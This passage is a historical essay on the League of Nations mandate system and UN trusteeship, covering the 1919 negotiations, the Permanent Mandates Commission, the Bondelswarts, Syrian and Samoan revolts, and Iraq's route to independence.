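# League of Nations Mandates and UN Trusteeship: Governing Peoples as a "Sacred Trust of Civilization"

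## How the mandate and trusteeship systems were built

Between 1920 and 1994, a handful of states governed foreign territories on behalf of an international organization. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920, called these territories mandates. The United Nations, which replaced the League after 1945, called them trust territories. They ranged from Iraq and Palestine to Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) and Nauru, a small Pacific island. In most of them, the governing state made the laws, raised the taxes and ran the police. In return it accepted, on paper, that it governed for the inhabitants' benefit, and it had to report every year to a body it did not control. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, described this duty as "a sacred trust of civilization."

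### The idea of a trust

Under a trust in English law, a trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. In the textbook case, the beneficiary is a child too young to manage an inheritance. The trustee has most of an owner's powers, but must produce accounts and may not profit from the position unless the terms of the trust allow it. A court can remove the trustee for a serious breach.

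The comparison of imperial rule to a trust is much older than the League. The British politician Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, applied it to the East India Company, a trading corporation that by his count ruled thirty million people and commanded an army of sixty thousand. Burke conceded that the Company had a valid charter and had paid for it, but he argued that all political power over other people should ultimately serve their benefit, which made it "in the strictest sense a trust." He concluded that whoever holds such power must answer to somebody for it, and that the power must end when its holder departs from its purpose. He told the House of Commons that Parliament still had control over the Company, even though it had sold the Company its authority.

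He thought the Company should forfeit its charter only for an abuse that was great, habitual and incurable in the Company as it stood, and that affected something important. He wanted the Company to answer to Parliament, which had granted its power, rather than to Indians.

A century later, the European powers wrote a weaker version of the duty into the Berlin Act of 1885, a treaty mainly about trade and navigation in central Africa. They bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to care for their improvement, according to the text in the "The World and Japan" Database.

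The Berlin Act also opened the Congo basin to the trade of all nations, so it already combined native welfare with open trade. But it did not require any power to report on how it treated the inhabitants. King Leopold II of Belgium held most of the basin for the next two decades and ran it on forced labor. By Burke's standard, the Act had the purpose of a trust but no provision for accountability or forfeiture.

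### The bargain of January 1919

When the peace conference opened in Paris in January 1919, Allied troops already occupied most of Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Jan Smuts, a South African general in the British war cabinet, had published the best-known plan for governing such places in a pamphlet the month before. He proposed that the League take charge of territories the collapsing empires had left behind and delegate their government to individual states.

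Smuts opposed annexations by the victors, except of Alsace-Lorraine and the German colonies, according to *The League of Nations*, a January 1919 press summary in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. He called the colonies' inhabitants "barbarians" who could not govern themselves, and his own country also wanted one of the colonies.

Woodrow Wilson, the American president, took up the scheme and also applied it to the German colonies. His Fourteen Points, the war aims he had announced a year earlier, gave the interests of colonial peoples equal weight with the claims of governments. The Daily News, in *Fate of German Colonies* (1919), reminded its New Zealand readers of that passage and called Wilson "the stumbling block to annexation."

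Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, three of the British Empire's self-governing dominions, had captured German territory and wanted to annex it. Their leaders made their case on 24 January, in a session recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held in M. Pichon's Room* (1919). David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, began by defining a mandate. One nation, the mandatory, would act as trustee for the League. All League members would have equal economic opportunity, and the mandatory could not exploit the "natives" commercially or militarily for its own benefit. Anyone wronged could appeal to the League. He named missionaries and concession-holders as people who might appeal, but did not mention inhabitants. He said the system did not differ materially from how Britain already ran its colonies, then asked the conference to let the three dominions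 annex the territory they had taken.

William Hughes of Australia argued on grounds of defense that New Guinea lay 82 miles from the Australian mainland and that the islands around it were as necessary to Australia "as water to a city." Smuts described South West Africa as a desert fit only for ranching and said nobody but neighboring South Africa could develop it. He also warned that refusing South Africa's claim would seem to justify the South Africans who had rebelled in 1914 rather than fight Germany. Lloyd George suggested that New Zealand might not think Samoa worth the expense if it could hold the islands only as a mandatory.

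Hughes also objected that a mandate would let the Japanese trade freely in Australian-run islands and "completely exterminate Australian trade" there, according to minutes of the British Empire delegation dated 28 January, which survive in *Diaries*, among the papers of the Australian war historian Charles Bean. The delegation asked Hughes, William Massey of New Zealand and Louis Botha of South Africa to draft a resolution.

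Lloyd George brought a compromise to the great powers on 30 January. The U.S. State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held at Mr. Pichon's Room* (1919) records that he proposed three kinds of mandate: one for peoples who were "civilized but not yet organized," such as those of Arabia; one for tropical colonies far from the mandatory; and one for countries that almost formed part of a neighboring power. He cited New Guinea as an example of a distant tropical colony, where the "open door" to foreign trade would apply. Australia later received New Guinea on the terms meant for neighbors, which did not include the open door.

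Wilson welcomed the paper but did not want to settle anything before the League had a constitution. To hand a people over forever and tell them "You never shall have a voice in your future," he said, would violate the conference's own principles. The "ward" needed a defined way to express itself and a responsible body to hear it. He also reassured the prospective mandatories that he expected three negative votes to block any action by the League's executive, so nobody could impose harmful conditions on them. Lloyd George answered that the speech "filled him with despair." By the end of the morning Wilson had accepted the resolutions provisionally, but Hughes was still waiting to hear from his government, and Japan's delegate was waiting for instructions from Tokyo.

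In a February 1919 report in Papers Past, the journalist Keith Murdoch explained that the text was provisional only in theory. It was formally a recommendation to a League that did not yet exist, but in his view it committed the powers to its conclusions. According to another account in Papers Past, it had eight clauses, two of them written to meet the dominions' objections. Murdoch proved right, since most of its wording went into Article 22 of the Covenant. Wilson had prevented formal annexation, but the dominions had obtained something close to it.

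The same few governments then chose the mandatories. On 7 May 1919, eight months before the Covenant came into force, they distributed most of the German colonies at a meeting at Versailles. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held in the Conference Room* (1919) contains no discussion of what the inhabitants wanted. It records a complaint from Vittorio Orlando, the Italian prime minister, whose country had received nothing. He said Italy was ready to carry its share if mandates were a burden, and had a right to share any advantages. The Allies allotted the Ottoman territories at San Remo in April 1920.

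### Article 22 and the three classes

Paragraph 1 of *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* covers only territories that the defeated states had lost in the war, so the victors' own colonies stayed outside the system. It describes the inhabitants of the lost territories as "not yet able to stand by themselves" amid the strains of modern life, makes their well-being and development a sacred trust, and calls for safeguards in the Covenant. Under paragraph 2, "advanced nations" willing to take on the task would exercise "tutelage" over these peoples on the League's behalf. Paragraph 3 requires mandates to differ according to a people's stage of development, the territory's location and its economy.

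Paragraphs 4 to 6 set out the three grades that officials soon labeled A, B and C:

- Paragraph 4 (class A) deals with former Ottoman communities whose independence the League could "provisionally" recognize, subject to advice and assistance from a mandatory "until such time as they are able to stand alone." Their wishes were to be a principal consideration in the choice of mandatory.
- Paragraph 5 (class B) makes the mandatory responsible for administration, especially in central Africa, with a list of prohibited abuses and a guarantee of equal trade for other League members.
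- Paragraph 6 (class C) allows the mandatory to govern remote, small or thinly populated territories, or ones next to its own, under its own laws "as integral portions of its territory."

The last three paragraphs concern supervision. Each mandatory had to send an annual report to the Council, the League's executive body. The Council would define the mandatory's powers where League members had not already agreed on them. A permanent commission would examine the reports and advise the Council.

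| Class | Territory | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq | United Kingdom, by way of a treaty with Iraq |
| A | Palestine, including Transjordan | United Kingdom |
| A | Syria and Lebanon | France |
| B | Tanganyika | United Kingdom |
| B | Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium |
| B | Togoland, in two parts | United Kingdom and France |
| B | Cameroons, in two parts | United Kingdom and France |
| C | South West Africa | South Africa |
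| C | New Guinea and nearby islands | Australia |
| C | Nauru | British Empire; Australia ran it for itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom |
| C | Western Samoa | New Zealand |
| C | Pacific islands north of the equator | Japan |

Each territory also had its own mandate, a short document with the detailed terms. In *The Ambassador in France (Wallace) to the Secretary of State*, Hugh Wallace, the American ambassador in Paris, sent Washington the drafts for the class B mandates. The drafts required the mandatory to respect native law and custom on land, and nobody could transfer native land to an outsider without the consent of the public authorities, which were the mandatory's own. They banned forced labor except for "essential public works and services," and then only for adequate pay. They required the mandatory to end the slave trade at once but slavery itself only as fast as "social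 conditions" allowed, and to control arms and liquor strictly rather than ban them.

The military rules barred bases, fortifications and native troops, except for local policing and defense. France's draft for Togoland added a sentence allowing France to use those troops outside the territory in a general war. On trade, citizens and companies of every League member were to have the same rights as the mandatory's own, including when bidding for concessions to exploit natural resources.

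These drafts also blur the line between the classes. Britain's draft for its part of Togoland, a class B territory, lets it govern the area "as an integral part of his territory," which is the language of class C. The real difference was in trade and land. Paragraph 6 carries over to class C only the safeguards "in the interests of the indigenous population." Equal trade protected foreign merchants, so class C mandates did not have to guarantee it, as Hughes had wanted. The mandate for South West Africa kept the rules on forced labor, arms and bases and banned the supply of spirits to "natives" outright. It had no article on land, and Smuts had described the territory to the conference as country for white ranchers to settle.

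The Covenant set the lightest terms for Class A mandates, but the final documents for this class departed furthest from the Covenant's terms. Paragraph 4 mentions only advice and assistance, yet the Palestine mandate gave Britain full powers of legislation and administration. The mandates for Palestine and for Syria and Lebanon also included equal-trade clauses and provisions for the mandatory's troops.

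To enforce the mandates, the class B drafts sent disputes between League members to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court. The East African draft also let member states sue there on behalf of their own citizens, but inhabitants could not sue at all. Article 22 contained no procedure for revoking a mandate, no right of petition and, outside class A, no stated end to the tutelage. The drafters had adopted the first consequence Burke drew from trusteeship, accountability, but not the second, that a trust ends when it is abused.

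The Permanent Mandates Commission received the mandatory powers' reports. The Council set it up in 1920 with nine members, most of them from states that held no mandates. It chose them as individuals for their competence, and they could not hold posts that made them directly dependent on their governments. Many had been colonial officials. Formally, they could read the reports, ask questions and give advice, but only the Council could act on that advice.

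### The Charter of 1945

The founders of the United Nations kept the idea of trust and set it out in three chapters of the Charter. In Chapter XI, every member with colonies of any kind accepts "as a sacred trust" the duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being and to develop self-government. This duty covered the victors' own empires, which Article 22 of the League Covenant had not. But supervision was weak. Colonial governments only had to send the Secretary-General technical statistics "for information purposes," and could withhold material for security or constitutional reasons. Chapter XI does not mention independence.

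Chapter XII of the United Nations Charter dropped the three classes of mandate. Under Article 76, the trusteeship system was to promote the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence," in line with each territory's circumstances and the "freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned." The Covenant had set such a goal only for class A mandates; the Charter set it for every trust territory, but gave no date for reaching it. Article 76 also called for respect for human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. It kept equal trade for UN members as an aim, provided it did not interfere with the others.

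Article 77 of the UN Charter opened the trusteeship system to three kinds of territory: existing mandates, territories detached from enemy states in the Second World War, and colonies that their rulers chose to put forward. No territory entered automatically, because each needed a UN-approved trusteeship agreement among "the states directly concerned," a phrase the Charter leaves undefined. The agreement named an administering authority, which could be one state, several states or the UN itself. Article 80 preserved existing rights until such agreements were in place. A mandatory could decline to sign, so this clause mattered a good deal when South Africa kept South West Africa out of the system.

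The military terms changed most. The Covenant had prohibited bases in class B and C mandates. Article 84 of the Charter instead requires the administering authority to ensure that the territory plays its part in international peace and security, and lets the authority use local facilities and volunteer forces for that purpose. A trusteeship agreement could also designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area. The Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto, supervised strategic areas instead of the General Assembly. Under Article 83, the aims of Article 76 still applied to the people of a strategic area, and the Security Council was to use the Trusteeship Council's help on political, economic, social and educational matters, but "without prejudice to security considerations." The only strategic area was the Pacific islands that the United States had taken from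 Japan.

Elsewhere, the Trusteeship Council handled daily supervision. Chapter XIII of the United Nations Charter gave a seat to every state that administered a trust territory and to every permanent member of the Security Council that did not. The General Assembly then elected enough other members to make the numbers of administering and non-administering states equal. Each member had one vote, and decisions needed a majority of those present and voting. When all members voted, the administering states could therefore block any decision by voting together. Each administering state also took part in reviewing its own reports.

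The Trusteeship Council, made up of governments, replaced the Permanent Mandates Commission, made up of experts. Commission members could speak for themselves but had no state behind them, while Council members spoke under instructions, so their criticism was a diplomatic act. The Council also had wider formal powers. Under Article 87 of the UN Charter, it could consider reports, accept petitions and examine them "in consultation with the administering authority," and arrange periodic visits to the territories at times agreed with that authority. The League Covenant mentions neither petitions nor visits. Under Article 88 of the Charter, the Council wrote the questionnaire that each annual report had to follow.

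*Operation of the Trusteeship System* (United Nations), a chapter in the UN's yearbook for 1959, describes the Trusteeship Council's annual routine. A special representative of the administering authority opened with a statement and took questions. The Council then debated conditions in the territory, with any general petitions and any visiting mission's report at hand. A drafting committee wrote up conclusions, and the Council voted on them and sent them to the General Assembly, or to the Security Council for the strategic area. The Council made recommendations, but the Charter gave it no means of compelling an administering authority to follow them.

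### The eleven trust territories

Ten of the eleven trust territories had been mandates. The exception was Somaliland, a former Italian colony that the UN placed under Italian administration for ten years. No state voluntarily placed a colony under trusteeship. None of the class A mandates became trust territories, because all except Palestine had become independent by 1946 and Britain gave up Palestine in 1948. The exits in this table follow the United Nations' *Trust Territories that have achieved self-determination*.

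| Trust territory | Administering authority | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Togoland (British) | United Kingdom | 1957, joined the Gold Coast to form Ghana |
| Somaliland | Italy | 1960, joined British Somaliland to form Somalia |
| Togoland (French) | France | 1960, independent as Togo |
| Cameroons (French) | France | 1960, independent as Cameroon |
| Cameroons (British) | United Kingdom | 1961, north joined Nigeria and south joined Cameroon |
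| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | 1961, independent |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 1962, divided into Rwanda and Burundi |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | 1962, independent |
| Nauru | Australia, for itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | 1968, independent |
| New Guinea | Australia | 1975, joined Papua to form Papua New Guinea |
| Pacific Islands (strategic area) | United States | 1990, Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and the Northern Marianas; 1994, Palau |

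According to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*, all eleven trust territories either became independent or voluntarily joined independent neighbors. That description doesn't quite fit the strategic area, which broke into four parts. Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau became self-governing in "free association" with the United States, and the Northern Marianas became an American commonwealth. After Palau left, the Trusteeship Council had no territory to supervise and suspended its operations on 1 November 1994.

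## The Permanent Mandates Commission and the revolts in South West Africa, Syria and Samoa

The Permanent Mandates Commission met 37 times between 1921 and 1939, always in Europe. The Commission as a body never inspected a mandate, and most of what it knew about a territory came from the government that ran it.

The Permanent Mandates Commission had nine members in 1923. The chairman, Marquis Alberto Theodoli, was an Italian politician. Frederick Lugard had governed Nigeria for Britain, Paul Beau had governed French Indochina, Alfredo Freire d'Andrade had governed Portuguese Mozambique, and Daniel van Rees had been a senior official in the Dutch East Indies. Pierre Orts, a Belgian diplomat, had negotiated the agreement that gave his country Ruanda-Urundi. The others were Anna Bugge-Wicksell, a Swedish lawyer and the only woman; Kunio Yanagita, a Japanese folklorist and former civil servant;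 and the Count de Ballobar, a Spanish diplomat.

Greenberg writes in *A World Made Safe for Empire*, a review of the historian Susan Pedersen's book on the Commission, that all the members believed in a European "civilizing mission." Pedersen counts five retired colonial governors, ministers or high officials among the original nine. The League later added a German member and a seat for William Rappard, the Swiss professor who had run its mandates office. Nobody from a mandated territory ever served on the Commission.

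### A year of supervision

In 1923 the Commission sat from 20 July to 10 August and reviewed eleven territories in classes B and C. It left out Palestine because the class A mandates were not yet legally in force.

Each review began with the mandatory's annual report. In 1921 the Commission had written a questionnaire for each of the two classes, with questions on slavery, labor, arms, liquor, land, schools, health and public finance, to guide these reports. The reports often came late. Rappard complained about this at the opening meeting, and his list of arrival dates in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) shows that the report on the British Cameroons reached Geneva that same day.

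The members first went through each report in private. Several specialized in particular subjects, such as Lugard in liquor, van Rees in land and Bugge-Wicksell in education. South Africa had addressed its report on South West Africa to its own parliament rather than to the League. Theodoli noted that the territory spent £79,000 on education exclusively for non-natives. Bugge-Wicksell could find no public schools for Africans, only a £765 grant to a mission's training college. Lugard pointed to the severe penalties for vagrancy and said that all Bushmen in the territory might count as vagrants. He also noticed that magistrates could send offenders to work for private employers instead of to prison. Van Rees complained that South Africa had still not answered the Commission's question from the year before about what rights Africans had to the land in their reserves.

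The mandatory's representative then came in to answer questions. Sir Edgar Walton, South Africa's high commissioner in London, appeared for South West Africa on 31 July. Someone posted in London could not always say much about a territory in Africa, and in 1924 the Council asked the mandatories to send the people who ran the territories. After that, governors and high commissioners often came.

After the representative left, the Commission drafted its observations for the League Council. The representative saw the text and could attach a reply. The Council usually accepted the observations and asked the mandatory power to act on them. The observations were mildly worded, and a request for more information was often a discreet criticism. The League then published the observations, the replies and the minutes of the questioning, which eventually ran to about 8,000 pages.

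According to Greenberg, the Commission could do little more than publicize abuses and hope for an outcry in the mandatory's own country, but governments cared enough about their standing with other Europeans to send senior politicians to defend their conduct. Some governments resented the publicity from the start. At the 1922 Assembly, the annual meeting of all League members, Sir Francis Bell of New Zealand objected that the Commission had addressed its report to the public instead of the Council. Theodoli replied in his opening speech the next year that keeping the Commission's observations from public opinion would be "most regrettable," though he agreed that the Council should see them first.

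The routine produced results, mostly on limited questions. In 1922 the Commission warned that the new border between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi harmed the people living there, and within a year Britain and Belgium had moved it. France repealed a decree in Togoland and the Cameroons after the Commission questioned whether it was compatible with equal trade. Valentine Dannevig, the Norwegian who succeeded Bugge-Wicksell, asked twice about child marriage in Palestine, and the British administration raised the minimum marriage age for girls to 14.

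The Commission could also be firm about the text of a mandate. In 1923 a mandatory asked whether it could accept volunteers from its mandated territory into the forces of a neighboring colony. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) records a unanimous answer that this would violate the spirit of the mandate, except where the French mandates for Togoland and the Cameroons expressly allowed it. Such questions suited a committee that worked from documents. Revolts were much harder for it to assess, because the rebels usually disputed the mandatory's account.

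### How inhabitants could complain

The League had to invent a procedure for petitions, and Britain, itself a mandatory, proposed one in 1922. Theodoli amended it slightly and got the members' agreement by letter. The Council adopted the rules on 31 January 1923.

Inhabitants of a mandated territory had to send petitions through the mandatory power, even when they were complaining about its administration. The mandatory could add comments before forwarding a petition to Geneva. People outside the territory could write directly to the Commission's chairman, who discarded anything he considered trivial and sent the rest to the mandatory for comment. The rules also excluded anonymous petitions, repeats of recent ones, and disputes that a local court could decide.

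Another rule barred petitions that conflicted with the Covenant or with the mandate itself. *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report, describes telegrams that Arab communities in Santiago, Chile, and in Paris sent against the Balfour Declaration, Britain's 1917 promise to support a Jewish national home in Palestine. The Commission refused to consider them because the declaration was part of the mandate's terms. People could therefore complain about how a mandatory governed them but not about being governed by it, which was the main grievance for many petitioners.

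In June 1927 Theodoli said that some inhabitants' petitions were not being allowed to reach Geneva. That December the British government assured Parliament that this did not apply to its territories, according to Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates. In the same answer, it admitted it had since emerged that one of them had refused to forward a petition.

People still petitioned, and the introduction to *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), the Toynbee Prize Foundation's interview with Pedersen, mentions thousands of them, from Samoa to Palestine. Few got what they asked for. Even a successful petition led only to a recommendation to the Council, and the changes in Tanganyika, Togoland and Palestine all began with the Commission's own questions and remarks.

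### The Bondelswarts, 1922

The Bondelswarts were herders and hunters in the dry south of South West Africa. They fought the Germans between 1904 and 1907, and the treaty that ended that war confined them to a reserve of about 1,700 square kilometers. When South Africa took over the territory, they asked for compensation for wartime losses, for guns to protect their animals, and for recognition of Jacobus Christian as their chief. The administration let Christian act as chief but did not formally recognize him.

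It also taxed their dogs. *High Treason* (Gordon 2022), an article on the revolt and the official inquiries into it, reports that the tax on a first dog rose from 5 shillings to 20 in April 1921, with higher rates for each additional dog. Workers earned 10 to 15 shillings a month. A year later the administration cut the tax to 10 shillings per dog, which was still most of a month's wages.

The Bondelswarts needed their dogs to protect their livestock. A Catholic missionary who had lived among them later testified that Christian had people bring their dogs to the main settlement to see whether the community could manage without them. Within about a week, jackals had killed many of the remaining sheep and goats. One member of South Africa's later inquiry felt it necessary to deny that the dog tax was meant to drive the Bondelswarts into farm work, and said its purpose was to protect wildlife.

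Abraham Morris, who had led guerrillas against the Germans, returned to the reserve from South Africa in April 1922. A crowd stopped a police sergeant from arresting him. Gysbert Hofmeyr, the territory's South African administrator, demanded that the Bondelswarts surrender the wanted men and all their guns. Christian answered that the guns were their property and that troops were already gathering.

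Hofmeyr made himself commander-in-chief and sent about 400 men with machine guns, artillery and aircraft. After a brief first engagement, the aircraft bombed the Bondelswarts and drove them toward the Orange River. Morris died on 3 June, and the rest surrendered a few days later. Gordon puts the dead at more than 115 men, women and children among the Bondelswarts and two on the government side.

Haiti, itself under American occupation, brought the affair before the League. In September 1922 its delegate, Dantès Bellegarde, told the Assembly that women and children had been massacred in the League's name. On his motion, the Assembly welcomed South Africa's promise of a full and impartial inquiry. It also asked South Africa to aid the survivors, return their remaining livestock and restore the local economy, and asked the Mandates Commission to look into the matter the following year.

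The three members of South Africa's inquiry disagreed. Two were mostly critical of the administration, while the third, a general, defended Hofmeyr. Jan Smuts, by then prime minister, sent the Commission their report without saying whether he accepted it. He also sent Major J. F. Herbst as a witness. Herbst had been the territory's secretary during the fighting and had helped suppress the revolt, and Theodoli remarked that he was an odd choice.

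The members spent days arguing about how to proceed. The Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society, a British campaign group, had written to name people who knew the affair well. Freire d'Andrade wanted to ask South Africa whether it objected to the Commission hearing them. Van Rees thought this would cast doubt on the South African report in advance. Beau said the Commission could not think of summoning "the natives themselves," and that missionaries tended to take their side. Rappard, still a League official then, reminded everyone that the Commission was not a court. They agreed to telegraph the society on 26 July, inviting detailed written information from "responsible persons" if it arrived before 31 July.

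The Commission had a divided report from South Africa, a memorandum by Hofmeyr, Herbst's answers and what the society could supply in five days, but no Bondelswart appeared before it. Lugard pointed out that South Africa had not sent the evidence its inquiry had collected.

The Commission still asked good questions. Van Rees asked whether the Bondelswarts had rebelled out of discontent or because they believed the government was about to attack them. He also asked whether such a mismatch of forces could count as policing, or whether the administration had treated people in its care as an enemy army. Herbst would not say whether Smuts shared the view that Africans existed only as cheap labor, or who had fired first, and Gordon notes that the members did not press him. On relief, Herbst said the survivors needed little and the men should go out and find work.

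The Commission could not agree on a verdict. The majority accepted that the administration had been right to act quickly once fighting was inevitable. But it traced the revolt to the dog tax, a vagrancy law and rules that kept Africans from holding their own branding irons. It found that timely intervention would have prevented the fighting and that the repression had been too severe. It also criticized Hofmeyr for commanding the troops himself, which left the Bondelswarts with no higher authority to appeal to. Theodoli went further in a separate statement, arguing that the administration had relied on force rather than persuasion and had governed for the colonists, when a mandate required it to put the Africans' interests first.

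When Herbst saw the draft, he asked to appear again and pleaded that criticism of Hofmeyr would make the territory almost impossible to govern. Walton then attacked the published report, writing that the white population would resent it and that it would only make Africans "more difficult to manage." In December 1923 the Council regretted a lack of understanding "on both sides."

South Africa changed little in response. The officials responsible were still in their posts when the Commission met, and the administration did not enlarge the reserve. Denys Reitz, a friend of Smuts, visited the district in 1925 and wondered how anyone could survive there. A court had sentenced Christian to five years in prison after a treason trial, but Smuts released him in 1924 under a general amnesty for political prisoners, granted for a planned visit by the Prince of Wales. Hofmeyr, who had just refused an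 appeal for clemency, presented the release to the Commission as an example of his own generosity.

### Syria, 1925 to 1926

The Syrian revolt was much larger. It began in July 1925 in the Jabal Druze, a mountain district in the south whose French governor had pushed through reforms and used forced labor on the roads. General Maurice Sarrail, the French high commissioner, invited Druze leaders to Damascus for talks and arrested them. The Druze rose and defeated a French column, and nationalists elsewhere in Syria joined them.

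On 18 October rebels entered Damascus. French guns and aircraft bombarded the city for two days and destroyed a large area around its old markets. Estimates of the dead vary widely, up to about 1,500. Unlike the killings in South West Africa, the destruction became international news while it was still happening, because foreign consuls and newspapers reported it.

The Commission was in session in Geneva that month, but France's annual report covered 1924, before the revolt began, so the members postponed Syria to a special session, which opened in Rome in February 1926. By then France had replaced Sarrail with a civilian, Henry de Jouvenel. Greenberg describes Sarrail as enraged by the Commission's view that he had no right to massacre rebels. But France recalled him months before the Rome session, and the scandal in Paris and abroad had more to do with it than the Commission did.

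To represent it in Rome, France sent Robert de Caix, a former mandate official who had helped design the division of Syria into separate states. He had far more information than the Commission did. Syrian exiles had sent petitions describing looting, burned villages and the display of rebels' corpses in Damascus, but the Commission could not formally question the petitioners. It criticized France for repeatedly changing how it governed Syria, for the conduct of some of its officials and for annual reports that had given little warning of trouble. It asked for fuller information in future, but upheld the mandate and urged Syrians to cooperate with France as the way to independence.

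In its report on this session, the Commission explained why it did not do more. It described its task as both supervising the mandatories and cooperating with them. If it only supervised, it said, it would naturally propose to visit territories or ask for inquiries on the spot in every difficult case. If it only helped, it would praise the mandatories and avoid any criticism that might reach their subjects and make governing harder. It admitted that doing both at once was difficult. Theodoli had described the Commission's role more warmly in 1923, when he said that nobody was keener than the Commission to make the mandatories' work easier.

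The Commission had good reason to value cooperation, because it got its information that way. A mandatory that felt it was on trial could send a junior official to Geneva and volunteer nothing. But cooperation worked worst in a revolt, when the mandatory had the most to hide. In May 1926, two months after the Rome session closed, French forces bombarded Damascus again, and over the following year they crushed the revolt.

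### The mandatories refuse a hearing

The Syrian case left the Commission's members dissatisfied with their own procedure. In June 1926 they told the Council that they had sometimes been unable to decide whether a petition was well founded, and suggested that in such cases it might be indispensable to hear the petitioners in person. At the same session they drew up a longer list of questions for the annual reports, including one on how much tax Africans paid and how much of that money the administration spent on their welfare.

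In September the Council sharply criticized the Commission. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, thought the new list of questions far too inquisitorial, and other critics attacked the Commission's use of petitions over Syria. The Council asked the mandatories whether the Commission should hear petitioners, and all of them said no. They argued that a hearing would set the petitioner and the mandatory against each other as if in a court, which was contrary to the nature of a mandate. They also said it would weaken the authority they needed to govern and encourage people who wanted disorder rather than reform.

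The Council agreed with them in March 1927, but left room for an exceptional procedure if the usual sources of information were inadequate in a particular case. Members could still meet petitioners privately, but the petitioners' answers would not be entered on the record beside the mandatory's.

Proposals for visits also failed. The members had discussed one in 1925, over a petition from Palestine. Rappard said that his own trip there had entirely changed his view of the country. Lugard replied that no mandatory could accept an inquiry that put it in the position of a defendant. The Council sent commissions to mandated territories, but mostly to settle borders and other specific disputes. It sent none to investigate the revolts in South West Africa, Syria or Samoa.

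### Western Samoa, 1927 to 1936

Samoans had reason to distrust New Zealand before the mandate began. In November 1918 its military administration let a ship carrying influenza dock at Apia, the capital, without quarantine. About 8,000 people died within weeks, roughly a fifth of the population.

The Mau, a movement for Samoan self-government, formed in 1926 and 1927. Its supporters stopped paying taxes, ignored officials and set up committees of their own. George Richardson, the administrator, freely used his power to banish chiefs from their villages and strip them of their titles. He also deported the movement's best-known leader, Olaf Nelson, a wealthy merchant with a Samoan mother and a Swedish father.

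The Mau's petition to the League was probably the strongest that the Commission received from any territory. About 8,000 Samoan men, most of the adult male taxpayers, had signed it, so New Zealand could hardly dismiss the movement as the work of a few agitators. The protest was almost entirely peaceful, so New Zealand could not use the usual argument that it was restoring order. Nelson traveled to Geneva in 1928 to present the case himself.

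The Commission refused to hear Nelson, but it heard Richardson, who had just left office, and New Zealand's high commissioner in London. Both described the Mau as the work of Nelson and other traders who resented Richardson's efforts to protect Samoans from them. The members largely accepted this account, cleared New Zealand of the main charges, and condemned Nelson for misleading what they saw as an impressionable people. If anything, they thought Richardson had been too lenient. New Zealand's own inquiry had cleared the administration, whereas a divided official inquiry in South West Africa had given the Commission grounds for criticism.

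On 28 December 1929 the Mau marched through Apia to welcome two of its supporters home. Police went to arrest one of the marchers, a fight broke out, and the police opened fire with rifles. A machine gun at the police station fired as well. As many as eleven Samoans died, including Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, a high chief and Mau leader who had been calling for peace. The crowd killed one New Zealand policeman.

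New Zealand responded by outlawing the Mau and sending marines to hunt its men through the bush, while Samoan women kept the movement going in the towns and villages. The administration remained nearly paralyzed for years. This changed because the Labour Party won New Zealand's election in late 1935. The new government sent a goodwill mission to Samoa the next year, made peace with the Mau and let Nelson come home.

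## Iraq and the test of readiness for self-rule

The Covenant allowed tutelage over the class A mandates only until their inhabitants were "able to stand alone," but gave no method for judging when they could. The League adopted one in 1931, after Britain asked it to release Iraq. Iraq was the only one of the fourteen mandated territories to become an independent state under the League, according to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, a summary of a talk by Pedersen.

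### Rule by treaty

Britain received the mandate for Iraq in April 1920, and by that summer much of the country was in revolt. Tribes along the Euphrates rose with the support of Shia clerics and Baghdad nationalists. Britain needed troops from India and months of fighting and bombing to defeat them. By common estimates, about 6,000 Iraqis and 500 British and Indian soldiers died. The campaign cost some £40 million, and British ministers began looking for a cheaper way to keep control.

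In 1921 the British made Faisal king of Iraq. He was a prince from western Arabia whom the French had driven out of Damascus the year before. Iraqi nationalists would not accept the word "mandate," so Britain never put its draft mandate into force and negotiated a treaty with Faisal's government instead. In the treaty, signed in October 1922, the king agreed to follow British advice on all important financial and international matters. The Iraqi assembly approved it in June 1924, after the British high commissioner threatened to have the assembly dissolved.

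The League Council accepted this treaty in place of a mandate text that September. *The Emancipation of Iraq from the Mandates System* (Evans 1932) sets out the terms. Britain answered to other League members for Iraq's compliance with the treaty, reported to the Council every year, and promised not to change the treaty without the Council's consent. The League therefore continued to treat Iraq as a British mandate, even though Britain dealt with the Iraqi government as an ally.

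In 1927 Britain promised to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932, provided the country kept making progress. Iraqi nationalists disliked the condition, and in 1929 Britain dropped it. Britain had now committed itself to Iraq's release from the mandate before the League had any standard for ending mandates.

Britain and Iraq signed a new treaty of alliance in June 1930. The treaty let Britain choose sites for air bases around Basra and one west of the Euphrates, and keep forces there. It stated that these forces would not amount to an occupation. Each country had to help the other in war. Under Article 11, reproduced in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 25/4 Anglo-Iraqi Treaty of Alliance, 1930*, the treaty would take effect as soon as Iraq joined the League and would last 25 years.

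Britain then had to persuade the Mandates Commission. *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, remarks on how unusual it was for a great power to try to convince skeptical outsiders that its own dependency was ready for independence. Most dependencies that wanted independence had had to fight for it.

### The conditions of 1931

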